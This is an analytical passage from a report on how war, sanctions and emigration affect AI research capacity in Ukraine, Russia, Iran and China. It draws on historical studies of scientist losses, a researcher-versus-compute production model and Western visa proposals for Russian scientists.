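According to Ukrainian government figures published in 2024, 5,542 scholars (6.3% of the total) were abroad, 4,887 (5.5%) had fled to other parts of the country, and 1,518 had joined the army. A press count the same year put the number killed at 146, including soldiers and victims of missile attacks. Hladchenko cites these figures but did not collect them.

*The Effects of War on Ukrainian Research* (De Rassenfosse, Murovana and Uhlbach, 2023) estimates that 18.5% of Ukrainian scientists had left the country. The estimate comes from a survey of 2,559 scientists between September and December 2022, weighted to match Ukraine's scientists by characteristics such as age and sex. Two surveys by UAScience.Reload, a Ukrainian initiative, found 14.7% abroad in spring 2022 and 12% that autumn.

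De Rassenfosse and colleagues think their survey probably underestimates the war's effects, because the scientists who suffered most were least likely to answer. That is reasonable for lost research time, but the survey overstates the share of scientists abroad if people without electricity in Kharkiv did not answer and people in Berlin did. The official count may understate that share by missing people who left without telling their employer. It also came later, when some had returned.

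Estimates based on the addresses scholars give on their papers are the lowest. Using these addresses, Hladchenko found that 1.9% of scholars at Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences, which runs most of the country's research institutes, and 2.9% of those at universities had moved abroad in 2023. This method misses many emigrants. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite another survey in which most Ukrainian scientists abroad were still working for their home institution, often on reduced pay or none. These scientists would presumably still give its address on their papers.

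The choice of database also affects estimates of how many scholars leave. Zaslavsky and Akbaritabar, in *Conflict-induced emigration of scientists from Ukraine to internal and international destinations*, studied the earlier war in the east. Luhansk and Donetsk lost up to 10% of their scholars within three years of 2014 according to Scopus data, but 6% according to OpenAlex data.

The fairest comparison with Russia uses one method for both countries. Ding counted more than 1,600 permanent departures from Ukraine in 2023, about 0.8% of the scholars in the Ukrainian dataset, and more than 5,500 from Russia, about 0.6% of the scholars in the Russian one. The gap is surprisingly small given that Ukraine was under bombardment. The method inflates departures in the last years of the data for both countries.

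Ding reaches a more dramatic conclusion from a statistical model in which yearly departures from Ukraine accelerated by about 2,900 a year after 2022. That can't be right if only about 1,600 people left in 2023, since departures could not have risen by more than 1,600 that year.

The gap is small partly because Ukraine has barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving. Women made up 55% of Ukrainian scientists but about 74% of those who left, according to de Rassenfosse and colleagues. Male scientists can get permits for short trips, and scientists can defer military service (Nazarovets, 2024, *The publication activity and migration trends of Ukrainian scientists*).

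This rule probably affects AI more than most fields because, as Hladchenko notes, men predominate in science and engineering. There seems to be no count of the Ukrainian AI researchers who left. Mobilisation pushed young Russian programmers to leave, but martial law kept most of their Ukrainian counterparts in the country. Ukraine may therefore have lost a smaller share of its AI researchers than of its scientists in general, the reverse of the Russian pattern. Some of those who stayed will have joined the army or moved into military technology.

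### Who left and where they went

Hladchenko compared 618 scholars who moved abroad in 2020–2021 with 782 who moved in 2022–2023. The study measured quality by citation impact over the five years before the move, dividing each paper's citations by the world average for its field and year. The later group's overall average was about 15% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance.

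This average does not show a change among the most-cited scholars. Among scholars leaving universities, the share with at least one paper in the world's most-cited 10% rose from 10.3% to 20.1%, or from roughly 30 people to 90. Mathematicians and computer scientists appeared in this group only after the invasion. At the academy, the share fell from 13.3% to 12.1%. In both periods, those who left were more likely to have a highly cited paper than those who stayed. Similarly, the most prolific tenth of scientists in the survey were 12% more likely to leave than the rest.

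Before the invasion, Russia was the most common destination for the academy's scholars, receiving 34. In 2022–2023 it received 19 and fell to fourth, behind Germany (28), China (23) and Poland (21). University scholars went mainly to Poland, Germany and Russia in both periods.

It seems odd that Russia remained so high on the list. Some moves recorded in 2022 will have happened before the invasion, and some scholars came from areas that Russia then occupied. Hladchenko removed institutions in occupied territory that Scopus had relabelled as Russian, and also found mistakes, such as a medical university listed as Russian even though it is in Kharkiv, a city Russia never captured.

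### Life in the host countries

In the survey, 58% of the emigrants had or expected a post at a foreign university or institute, but only 14% had a contract there lasting more than a year. Leaving Ukraine also made a scientist more likely to leave research. Even so, 87% of those abroad thought their stay would improve their scientific abilities.

Ding looked at where Ukrainian emigrants' names appeared in papers' author lists. In many fields the first author does most of the work and the last leads the group. In Germany, Britain, the United States, Poland and most other major host countries, Ukrainians were increasingly listed in the middle, and the share of such papers rose by perhaps 10 to 20%. In Armenia and Slovenia, they moved fairly quickly into the first and last positions, which Ding attributes to smaller academic communities with fewer barriers.

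Emigrants also changed topics, publishing more on particle physics, which has large international teams, and less in several areas of medicine and materials science that depend on particular patients or equipment. Large teams have many middle authors, so the change of topic could explain some of the shift towards middle authorship. But Ding finds the same shift in other fields, including the social sciences. Ding also thinks that emergency fellowships contribute by placing newcomers in existing teams instead of giving them their own.

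De Rassenfosse and colleagues estimated that only about 2.5% of all Ukrainian scientists were likely to stay abroad permanently. But they surveyed scientists in the war's first autumn. The figure is probably higher now, because four years later some of those abroad will have children in German schools and fewer contacts at home.

### Research under bombardment

About 40% of the scientists who stayed were doing less research by late 2022. One in ten had stopped completely. Almost a quarter had lost access to important resources such as laboratories or materials, and 15% could reach their institution only online. One respondent in optics said power cuts and bombing had made complex experiments almost impossible.

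The average scientist's research time, counting both those who left and those who stayed, fell from 13 hours a week to about 10. De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe this as a loss of about a fifth of Ukraine's research capacity, but the figure is rough. They treated missing answers as zero hours, which exaggerates the loss if people skipped the question about the present more often than the one about the past. They also counted work that emigrants did in foreign laboratories, which understates the loss if that work does little for Ukraine.

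Ding found that scholars who stayed wrote more about economic recovery, education reform and farming, and less about some areas of basic physics. Like the Russian results, these are straight-line trends since 2014, so they do not show how much changed after 2022.

Among scholars who stayed in Ukraine, the share of international collaborations that were with Western and Northern Europe rose from 18.7% in 2021 to 30.6% in 2023, while the same share fell in Russia. Some of the Ukrainian increase comes from emigration, because a scientist in Kyiv who keeps writing papers with a colleague who has moved to Munich now counts as having a German collaborator.

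Dual affiliations also became more common. Hladchenko (2026), in *Foreign co-affiliations and performance measurement of universities*, found that between 2020 and 2023 the share of articles with an author who listed both a Ukrainian and a foreign address rose from 12.0% to 17.1% at the academy and from 5.9% to 10.6% at universities. These papers received far more citations than purely Ukrainian ones. Dual affiliations keep researchers connected to home, but they also make Ukrainian institutions look stronger than they are, since a foreign laboratory may have done much of the work.

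Foreign support could not solve Ukraine's shortage of research money. Ding cites a 38.5% fall in Ukrainian research spending by 2022. That year the academy received 61.2% of state research funding, while universities competed for 16.9%. Universities got no basic research funding until 2026. Even without the invasion, a university machine-learning group would have struggled to buy a GPU cluster.

### Military AI and battlefield data

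War has given Ukraine battlefield images for AI research that few other countries have. Training a model to recognise camouflaged tanks from a drone takes thousands of pictures of them in smoke and bad light, and Ukraine collects such pictures every day.

Ukraine's military gathers footage through DELTA, battlefield management software that Ukrainian developers began building in 2015. Troops upload video of their strikes, and specialists at Brave1, a state programme that links soldiers with engineers, check it. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports defence ministry figures of about 105,800 recorded drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October. A hit does not always destroy its target, but even footage of a failed strike is useful training data.

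A second system, Avengers, trains models to recognise what the cameras record. The ministry says its models analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Nobody outside the military can check the 70% figure, and "help identify" could include cases where a model only confirms what a pilot has already seen.

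Ukraine began offering its battlefield data to allies in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026). In August it agreed to make Britain the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs. Up to 12 British defence companies can train models on 5 million frames, but the data may not leave the Ukrainian platform, according to Mukhina's *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (2026). Five million frames would be only about 55 hours of continuous video at 25 frames a second, so their value presumably lies in the variety of scenes and in the labels identifying what they show.

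Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that Kyiv is using its data to gain leverage over stronger countries. Keeping the data on its own platform helps, because companies have to come back whenever they want to train a new model. The leverage could shrink quickly after a ceasefire, as weapons change and the images become outdated.

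Whether this adds to AI research capacity is less clear. Much of the work is adapting known image-recognition methods, which Ukraine's engineers evidently do well. The work also relies on foreign software. Digital State's *Ukraine launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to train AI models* explains that the Dataroom, where Ukrainian defence developers with security clearance train models, runs on platforms from the American company Palantir. Palantir could in principle withdraw, as other American companies did from Russia.

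### A Ukrainian language model

Ukraine is also building a national language model, Syaivo ("radiance"). The digital ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar agreed in June 2025 that Kyivstar would pay for and build the model while the state organised experts and data.

The release of Ukraine's national language model, Siaivo, has been delayed repeatedly. The Ministry of Digital Transformation first promised a version by December 2025, then public testing in late spring 2026. In June 2026 the team was still finishing a trial model with 4 billion parameters to test the process before training a larger one, according to the business news site Ekonomichna Pravda. Its article *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027 року* (2026) reports that the minister, Oksana Ferchuk, now expects a test version by the end of December 2026 and public access in January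 2027.

Collecting Ukrainian text has been the main difficulty, and sanctions did not cause any of the delay. According to the news site InternetUA, the team is gathering text from about 90 state bodies, universities and media organisations, and the state archives alone have supplied more than 10 terabytes, though some of the material is still on paper. In November the developers were still recruiting volunteers to check machine-read text against the original scans.

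Syaivo's developers are adapting Gemma, Google's open-weight model family, rather than training a model from scratch. Reports disagree on whether they started from Gemma 3 or Gemma 4. In Russia, T-Bank similarly adapted Alibaba's Qwen. Ukraine's two best-known existing models, Lapa and MamayLM, are also adaptations of open-weight models. Lapa comes from a community of Ukrainian developers, and MamayLM comes from INSAIT, an institute in Bulgaria. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* tested versions of both, all built on Gemma 3.

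Adapting a model can work well for a language with relatively little text online. *An End-to-End Ukrainian RAG for Local Deployment* (2026) cites results from MamayLM's developers in which the 12-billion-parameter model matches or beats Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Ukrainian tasks. This advantage may not last. InternetUA reported that when the digital ministry launched a ranking of models in Ukrainian in August 2026, the leaders by average rank included MamayLM, Lapa and Google's Gemma 4, which had not been adapted to Ukrainian. Lapa's developers had used the same testing method during training, so its score may overstate its ability.

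Ukrainians can open accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least outside the occupied territories, but the ministry does not want the state to depend on them. In July 2026 ZN.UA, citing Reuters, reported that Ukraine would favour models it can run on its own servers without a supplier controlling them remotely. A month earlier, an American government order had led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. That shutdown illustrates the risk of depending on a supplier, though the ministry's preference may well predate it.

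### What Russia lost and Ukraine did not

| Input | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| People | Net loss of about 0.8% of researchers a year in 2022–2024 | 6.3% abroad by the official count; most men unable to leave |
| Chips | Imports of AI chips 84% lower in 2024 than before the war | No sanctions, but little money to buy them |
| Cloud services and AI models | American suppliers withdrew | Available |
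| Research money | Planned AI funding from outside the state budget cut from 160 billion roubles to 14 billion | Research spending down 38.5% by 2022 |
| European research programme | Expelled from Horizon Europe | Fully associated with Horizon Europe |
| Buildings | Largely intact until October 2026 | Damage at about a quarter of universities by July 2023 |

Only Russia lost its legal supply of chips, its American cloud accounts and much of its formal cooperation with Europe. Ukraine kept all of these, but they were not enough to produce a strong AI research sector. Sber trained a large language model from scratch under sanctions, while Ukraine, which could legally have rented the GPUs, has adapted American models. Sber had large supercomputers from before the war and the budget of Russia's largest bank. No Ukrainian organisation had resources on that scale, and Ukraine has more urgent uses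 for the money during the war.

Access to hardware and cloud services still makes a large difference to recovery. A Ukrainian department that loses its servers can accept donated ones or continue on a foreign cloud account the same week, if someone pays, whereas Yandex had to look for spare space inside Russia.

Iran has faced both war and sanctions, so its universities have been bombed and have no legal way to replace the equipment. Sharif University's AI centre has to rebuild with smuggled or domestically available hardware.

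## Which loss does more harm, people or machines?

Russia and Iran lost people, chips and foreign contact at roughly the same time, so it is hard to tell from those two countries alone how much harm each loss did. Economists have studied older cases in which scientists lost mainly one of these, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. In those cases, losing people did more lasting harm than losing buildings, and losing a few leading people did the most. None of the cases involved a field that uses as much equipment as AI.

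### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities in 1933, and Allied bombers later destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses both events to compare how losing people and losing physical capital affect departments. How many staff a department lost depended on how many were Jewish or opposed the regime, and how many buildings it lost depended on where the bombs fell. Neither had much to do with whether its research was already improving or declining, so later differences between departments were probably due to the losses.

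A 10% loss of scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a unit based on how much output normally varies), and the drop persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily.

By Waldinger's estimates, losing a given percentage of researchers did four times as much immediate harm as losing the same percentage of equipment. But Russia lost a much smaller share of its researchers than of its AI chip imports. Lovakov's rate implies a loss of 2.4% of researchers for 2022–2024, while yearly imports of AI chips fell by 84%. If Waldinger's estimates carried over directly, which is doubtful, losing those researchers would do about as much harm as losing 10% of equipment. German universities could also rebuild and buy new instruments after the war, while Sharif University has no legal supplier for the GPUs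 it lost.

### Cut off from the best research

The First World War separated scientists but left most laboratories in Britain, Germany and the United States standing. Journals from the other side arrived late, conferences admitted only one camp, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not fall disproportionately. Scientists avoiding enemy work out of patriotism would presumably have stopped citing those papers too, so most of the change probably came from not knowing about the new work.

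To estimate the harm, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on leading research from the other camp, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on leading research at home, such as American biology. After 1914 the biochemists' yearly output of papers in top journals fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. The result held when the researchers left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons, and when they allowed for wartime changes specific to each field within each camp.

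Access to the very best work mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The drop in papers published was 5 to 15 times as large among the more productive half of scientists as among the less productive half, partly because the more productive half had published more to begin with.

Isolation now does less of this kind of harm, because a machine-learning researcher in Moscow can read a new preprint on the day it appears. Iran's internet shutdown in 2026 was closer to the conditions of 1914. But the leading AI companies publish little about how they train their best models. Some of that knowledge spreads only when people change jobs or talk to each other, and a researcher who can't get a visa misses those conversations.

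### Soviet mathematicians

The emigration that followed the collapse of the Soviet Union is the closest parallel to Russia's losses since 2022. Of 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, 1,051 (8.6%) moved abroad. Borjas and Doran's *Which Peers Matter?* studies the mathematicians who stayed.

Comparing stayers who lost many colleagues with stayers who lost few would be misleading if people tended to leave weak departments or dying fields. Borjas and Doran therefore relied on Jewish mathematicians' stronger motive to leave, which came from the discrimination they had faced. Nobody choosing a topic or co-author in the 1980s could have known that Jewish colleagues would soon be free to emigrate in large numbers, so the share of Jewish colleagues predicts who lost peers but doesn't indicate who was already failing.

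The effect depended on who had left:

- Stayers published about 7% more papers a year for every 10 percentage points of emigration among people working on the same topics. They had fewer rivals for posts and journal pages.
- Losing colleagues in the same department, or ordinary co-authors, had no consistent effect.
- The 5% of stayers with the best co-authors published 8% less for every 10% of their co-authors who emigrated.

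These figures leave out the many papers that the emigrants would have written at home. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran's companion study of the receiving country, gives average output for each group. Those averages imply that the 8.6% who left had written about 15% of Soviet mathematicians' papers between 1978 and 1991, and that those papers had earned about 30% of the citations by 2009. Some of the citations must have come because the emigrants became better known in the West. Even so, this emigration was more selective than the departure of Russian software developers in 2022, when the 11.1% who moved had made 14.0% of the code contributions.

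The United States received 336 of the emigrants. Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians who worked on the same topics as the Soviets with Americans in fields the Soviets had neglected, such as statistics. Americans whose interests fully overlapped with the Soviets' produced about a third less because of the competition. The newcomers' papers roughly made up the difference, so the total amount of American mathematics hardly grew. The number of university posts and the attention mathematicians could give to new papers were both more or less fixed.

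When researchers leave a country with a fixed stock of GPUs, those who stay each have a larger share of the machines and can run more experiments.

Soviet mathematics also shows how far good researchers can get without much equipment. Despite stricter controls on foreign contact than Russia has today, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one. Soviet computer science was much weaker, partly because the state gave less money to fields that needed machines. Ding found a similar divide among Russian and Ukrainian scholars, who wrote less in fields that depend on costly resources, whether they had left or stayed. Much of modern AI depends on such resources.

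### A year's salary

Scientists who stay in the country may still leave research. After the Soviet collapse many of them received almost no pay, and in 1993 a foundation set up by George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to scientists who had published at least three papers since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) compares scientists who just met the cut-off with those who just missed it, who were otherwise likely to be similar. Among these scientists, the grants more than doubled publications and kept more people in research, and the effects lasted.

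More than 28,000 scientists received $500 each, about $14 million in total. Grants in rich countries usually have small effects because a rejected applicant can find money elsewhere. Ganguli attributes the large effect of these grants to how much talent the country had relative to its funding.

An earlier version of the study, also titled *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011), suggests that the $500 grants reduced emigration only in Moscow. A further $1,000 for the research teams of the top scientists seems to have made emigration easier, probably by helping them publish until a foreign job came up.

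Keeping a scientist in research was cheap because most of the money went on food and rent. Covering those expenses would keep a theorist working today, but $500 rents one GPU for only a few hundred hours.

### Why a few people matter so much

Waldinger found that dismissing star scientists did far more damage than dismissing others, because stars attract other successful scientists, and a department that loses one hires weaker people for years. An earlier study of his, which Borjas and Doran describe, found that doctoral students did worse after their eminent supervisors had to leave Germany. A companion study found that the professors who remained in the same departments did not publish less. Most of the long-term harm therefore probably came from weaker recruitment and training, not from lower output among the colleagues who stayed.

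Losing a direct collaborator is the exception, but Borjas and Doran found a clear loss only among people whose co-authors had been outstanding and who could not easily find another of the same quality.

The number of people who leave is a poor guide to how much harm emigration does. Russia's loss of half the professors in one St Petersburg mathematics faculty, or of many of the specialists behind Sber's image generator, may have hurt its research more than thousands of other departures. Some of the harm will appear only when the students those professors and specialists would have trained are due to start their careers.

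### Adding compute

Chemists in 1930s Germany needed laboratories, but equipment rarely set the pace of research as it does in AI, where an idea for training large models is worth little until someone tests it on many GPUs. How much a country loses when its researchers leave then depends on how well people and compute can replace each other. Economists often describe this with a formula called a constant-elasticity production function:

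Y = [0.5·L^ρ + 0.5·C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

- **Y** is research output, scaled so that a rival country produces 1.
- **L** is the number of researchers and **C** the amount of compute, each as a share of the rival's.
- The two **0.5**s are weights, which here give people and compute equal importance.
- **σ**, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%.
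- **ρ** carries the same information as σ in a form that suits the calculation.

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, is above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing chips, for instance by designing smaller experiments or choosing better ones. When σ is below 1, researchers have more ideas than they have GPUs to test them.

Suppose a country has as many researchers as its rival but 5% of the compute (L = 1, C = 0.05), and then half of its researchers leave.

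If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/C). Output is 1/(0.5 + 10), or 0.095, before the departures and 1/(1 + 10), or 0.091, afterwards. It falls by only about 5% because compute is so scarce that its term, 10, makes up nearly all of the denominator, and that term has not changed.

If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and Y = (0.5·√L + 0.5·√C)². Output falls from 0.374 to 0.217, a drop of about 42%.

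The table adds some other cases. When σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to the square root of L times C.

| Fall in output | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with 5% of the rival's compute loses half its researchers | 5% | 29% | 42% |
| The same country loses 11% of its researchers | 0.6% | 6% | 9% |
| The same country loses half its remaining compute | 49% | 29% | 10% |
| Country with as much compute as the rival loses half its researchers | 33% | 29% | 27% |

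The last row shows that σ hardly matters for a country with plenty of chips, which loses about 30% of its output either way.

In a country short of chips, the harm from emigration depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If σ is 0.5, a government that has already cut off a rival's chips gains almost nothing at first by luring away its researchers. When half of them leave, those who remain each have twice as many GPU hours and produce nearly twice as much. If σ is 2, the chip controls have left the rival with 37% of the other country's output, and emigration removes a large part of that.

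Even with σ at 0.5, the departures could matter later. If the country found a new supplier and its compute rose to half of the rival's, its output would be 25% lower than if it had not lost half its researchers. Chips can arrive within months of a deal, while the departments Waldinger studied were still producing less long after their scientists had gone.

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, which the historical studies contradict. Tadepalli (2026) objects to the same assumption in standard models of AI progress in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Those models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A rough correction is to weight each researcher by past output. The Soviet emigrants would then make up 15% of L instead of 8.6%, or 30% if weighted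 by citations.

C also combines different uses of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes compute for experiments, for running AI systems that help with research, and for training finished models. Open-weight models save a sanctioned country most of the training compute, since a foreign company has already trained them, but they provide no compute for experiments.

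### What is σ for AI research?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the main attempt to measure σ, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek that covers parts of 2014 to 2024. If laboratories choose the cheapest mix of people and compute, σ can be estimated from how far they shifted towards compute as GPU time became cheaper relative to salaries.

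Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, at 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. They then changed only the measure of compute, using the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, because useful experiments may have to grow with the leading models. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

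The two estimates disagree because two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of computing became much cheaper, and laboratories bought more of it and spent a smaller share of their budgets on wages, as expected if computing and researchers are substitutes. The price of one experiment near the size of the latest models rose faster than wages because the models grew so fast, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as expected if experiments and researchers are complements.

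The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include sales and office staff. The biggest problem is how research compute was estimated. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which probably pushes that estimate of σ towards zero.

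The first estimate is probably too high. The companies were buying more compute anyway, because larger models worked better and investors were willing to pay. Chips happened to get cheaper over the same years, so a regression with so few observations will overstate the effect of price.

Later work does not seem to have produced a better estimate. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, but that figure measures how far extra work on one research task, such as writing code, can make up for too little on another, such as choosing what to test.

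All four companies also had far more compute than any laboratory in Russia or Iran, so even a precise estimate might not apply there. For training large language models, σ is probably well below 1, because ingenuity can't replace a thousand missing GPUs. It is probably higher for optimisation theory or recognising vehicles from a drone, where a good idea can be tested on a few machines.

Researchers can also move from problems that need many chips to problems that need fewer. Over several years, this would make a country less dependent on chips than its laboratories are in any one month. Emigration would then do more harm, because the people leaving would be the ones doing the research in which the country can still compete.

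### China

China seems to show that people can make up for missing chips. The United States put a 25% tariff on Chinese goods in 2018 and has restricted sales of its best AI chips since 2022, yet the best open-weight models are Chinese. ORF Middle East reports that China's direct imports of American chips had fallen 72.3% by 2021, and that the gap between the two countries' leading models has shrunk from an average of 6.3 years in 2018 to "effective parity".

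Neither figure is as impressive as it looks. A tariff makes chips more expensive but doesn't stop anyone from buying them, and direct imports don't include the many American-designed chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. According to a footnote, the 6.3 years came from an analysis of research quality, not tests of models, so it can't be compared with today's gap. "Parity" also overstates the case, since the best Chinese models are still some months behind.

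China did have the people. Many of its best AI students once left for American universities and stayed there, but more now study and work at home, and DeepSeek hired mainly from Chinese universities. China has had no wave of departures like Russia's in 2022, and its pool of researchers was already much larger than Russia's, judging by how many more AI papers it published in the 2010s.

Some of their work replaced chips directly. The DeepSeek design that Sber borrowed, for example, gets more out of each GPU. An engineer who halves the computing a training run needs has in effect doubled the laboratory's chips for that run.

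But China was never as short of chips as the country in the worked example. Its companies had bought many Nvidia GPUs before the controls began and could legally buy weaker versions for some time afterwards. They also used smuggled and Chinese chips. ORF Middle East adds that the state directs much of the country's industrial finance and that China overtook the United States in total research spending in 2024, after adjusting for prices.

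With that much compute, China's success is weak evidence about σ. If a country has as many researchers as its rival and 30% of the compute, the formula gives it 46% of the rival's output when σ is 0.5 and 60% when σ is 2. No available measure of national AI research is accurate enough to distinguish the two. A country producing half as much research can also stay only months behind by learning from what the leader publishes and sells.

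Russia lost researchers and China mostly kept them, but comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of talent, because China also had a bigger economy, many more competing AI companies and its own chip industry.

### When AI does the research

AI systems that write code and run experiments do a researcher's work but need chips to run on. Whitfill and Wu assume that an AI could one day do everything a human researcher does, so they count a laboratory's research labour as its human staff plus the number of AI researchers its chips can run. A laboratory with plenty of compute could then run another copy of the AI to replace an employee who left. A laboratory in Moscow or Tehran would have to take the GPUs from its own experiments, and American companies do not offer it access to theirs. Human researchers would therefore keep their value longest in the countries with the fewest chips.

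Tadepalli instead assumes that AI can do only some research tasks, though that share grows over time. Because the tasks complement each other, the ones that only humans can do become the bottleneck. With his σ of 0.61, a laboratory with unlimited compute that can hand half its tasks to AI could do at most about six times as much research as its staff could alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be nearly 370 times as much.

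In both cases the limit is proportional to the number of human researchers, so a laboratory that lost half its researchers would lose half its potential. Emigration would then do more harm as AI improved, but only where there was enough compute to get near the limit. A laboratory that can run only as many AI researchers as it has people, and can hand over half its tasks, doubles its research instead of multiplying it by six. The same person could get much more done after moving to a company with abundant GPUs, which gives researchers in chip-poor countries another reason to leave.

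Tadepalli also simulated whether this process could sustain itself, with AI progress accelerating even if the number of chips and researchers stayed the same. That happened in 49% of his simulations. The main uncertainty was how fast AI systems become cheaper to run. His model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so a shortage of it would make acceleration less likely than 49%.

Whitfill and Wu's model includes AI systems that do AI research, and whether their progress can run away depends on the same σ as the harm from emigration. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips holds back progress no matter how many AI systems do research, except under an assumption about how easily new ideas come that Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is 1 or more, runaway progress is possible. A government that expects AI to improve itself rapidly without more chips is in effect assuming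 that σ is at least 1, so it should also expect a chip-poor rival to lose 29% or more of its output if half its researchers leave. A government that expects a chip shortage to hold back AI systems doing research should expect much less harm from drawing away a chip-poor rival's human researchers.

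## Does giving researchers a way out weaken the state they leave?

As researchers left Russia in 2022, some Western officials reasoned that easier visas could bring out others who wanted to leave and deprive the Russian state of people it needed. Such visas are a talent lever, a policy that affects where researchers live, whom they work for or whom they collaborate with.

A government can offer researchers a way out to weaken a rival, to strengthen itself or to protect the researchers. Officials tend to combine these aims in speeches, but each would lead to a different scheme. To weaken Russia, it would make sense to seek out the engineers who work most closely on Russian weapons, and it would hardly matter whether they ended up in Boston or Dubai. To strengthen itself, a government would choose the best researchers from any country. To protect people, it would start with those in most danger,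 many of whom are historians and journalists.

### The American proposals

On 28 April 2022, as part of a request for aid to Ukraine, President Biden asked Congress to change immigration law for Russian scientists and engineers. The proposal, set out in the White House's *FY 2022 Emergency Supplemental Assistance to Ukraine* (2022), would have let Russians with an advanced degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics apply for a green card, which gives permanent residence, without an American employer to sponsor them. It named 22 relevant fields, including AI. Its stated purpose was to attract Russian talent and "undercut Russia's innovative potential".

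Lawmakers dropped the green card provision from the Ukraine bill within weeks, according to the Center for Immigration Studies' *Green Card Provisions Dropped Ukraine Bill*. The center, which favours less immigration, made the fair complaint that the White House had never explained how giving Russians green cards would undercut Russian innovation.

In May 2025, Representatives Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a narrower version, the *Countering Russian Innovation and Safeguarding Individual Scientists Act of 2025* (CRISIS Act).

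| | White House request, 2022 | CRISIS Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Master's or doctorate in STEM | Doctorate in STEM |
| Job offer | Not needed | Not needed |
| Yearly limit | None | 3,000, including spouses and children |
| Target for a decision | 90 days from a complete application | 90 days from a complete file |
| Security checks | Left to officials | As strict as for refugees, with an interview |
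| Duration | Four years | Fiscal years 2026–2029 |
| Outcome | Dropped in May 2022 | No committee has considered it |

T-invariant's *Brains Won't Drain Themselves* says that the act could bring 12,000 specialists out of Russia in four years. That is too high, because family members count toward the act's limit. If the average scientist brought a partner and one child, about 1,000 scientists a year could come. Russia was already losing roughly 2,700 researchers a year at Lovakov's rate, so the act would increase that by at most about a third, and by less in practice because some of the 1,000 would have left anyway. One of the four fiscal years has also ended.

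Security checks are a bigger obstacle than the limit. A Russian scientist needs clearance from several American agencies even for a two-week conference, and T-invariant's interviewees say this can take a year or longer. The 90-day target would not help much, since the 90 days begin only when officials have all the information they need.

A Moscow student told T-invariant that dozens of physics, mathematics and computer science students had applied for American internships in 2024 and 2025, and that all were refused visas while historians, journalists and political scientists received them. If this account is typical, the United States turned away the people the White House had said it wanted. In January 2026 the United States suspended immigrant visas for Russians indefinitely. The CRISIS Act would admit only people otherwise eligible for such a visa, so it might not get anyone in even if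 it passed.

### Other ways out

Europe has no equivalent of the American proposals, only small schemes for Russian scientists run by individual institutions or research agencies. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences offers three-year Arnold Fellowships to mathematicians and theoretical physicists from Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. *Putin's War* (2025), a commentary on the defence website SLDinfo, quotes the institute's aim of supporting Russian scientists "at the expense of Russian science".

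Anyone with a Jewish parent or grandparent may settle in Israel, so it did not need a special scheme. Israel received 7% of the Russian researchers whose moves appeared in the ORCID register, up from 2.5% before the war, according to Re: Russia's *Chronicles of Devastation* (2024). If the same share held for the 2,500 departures that journalists estimated, about 175 researchers would have gone to Israel. The Baltic states and some other eastern European countries made it harder for Russian researchers to come.

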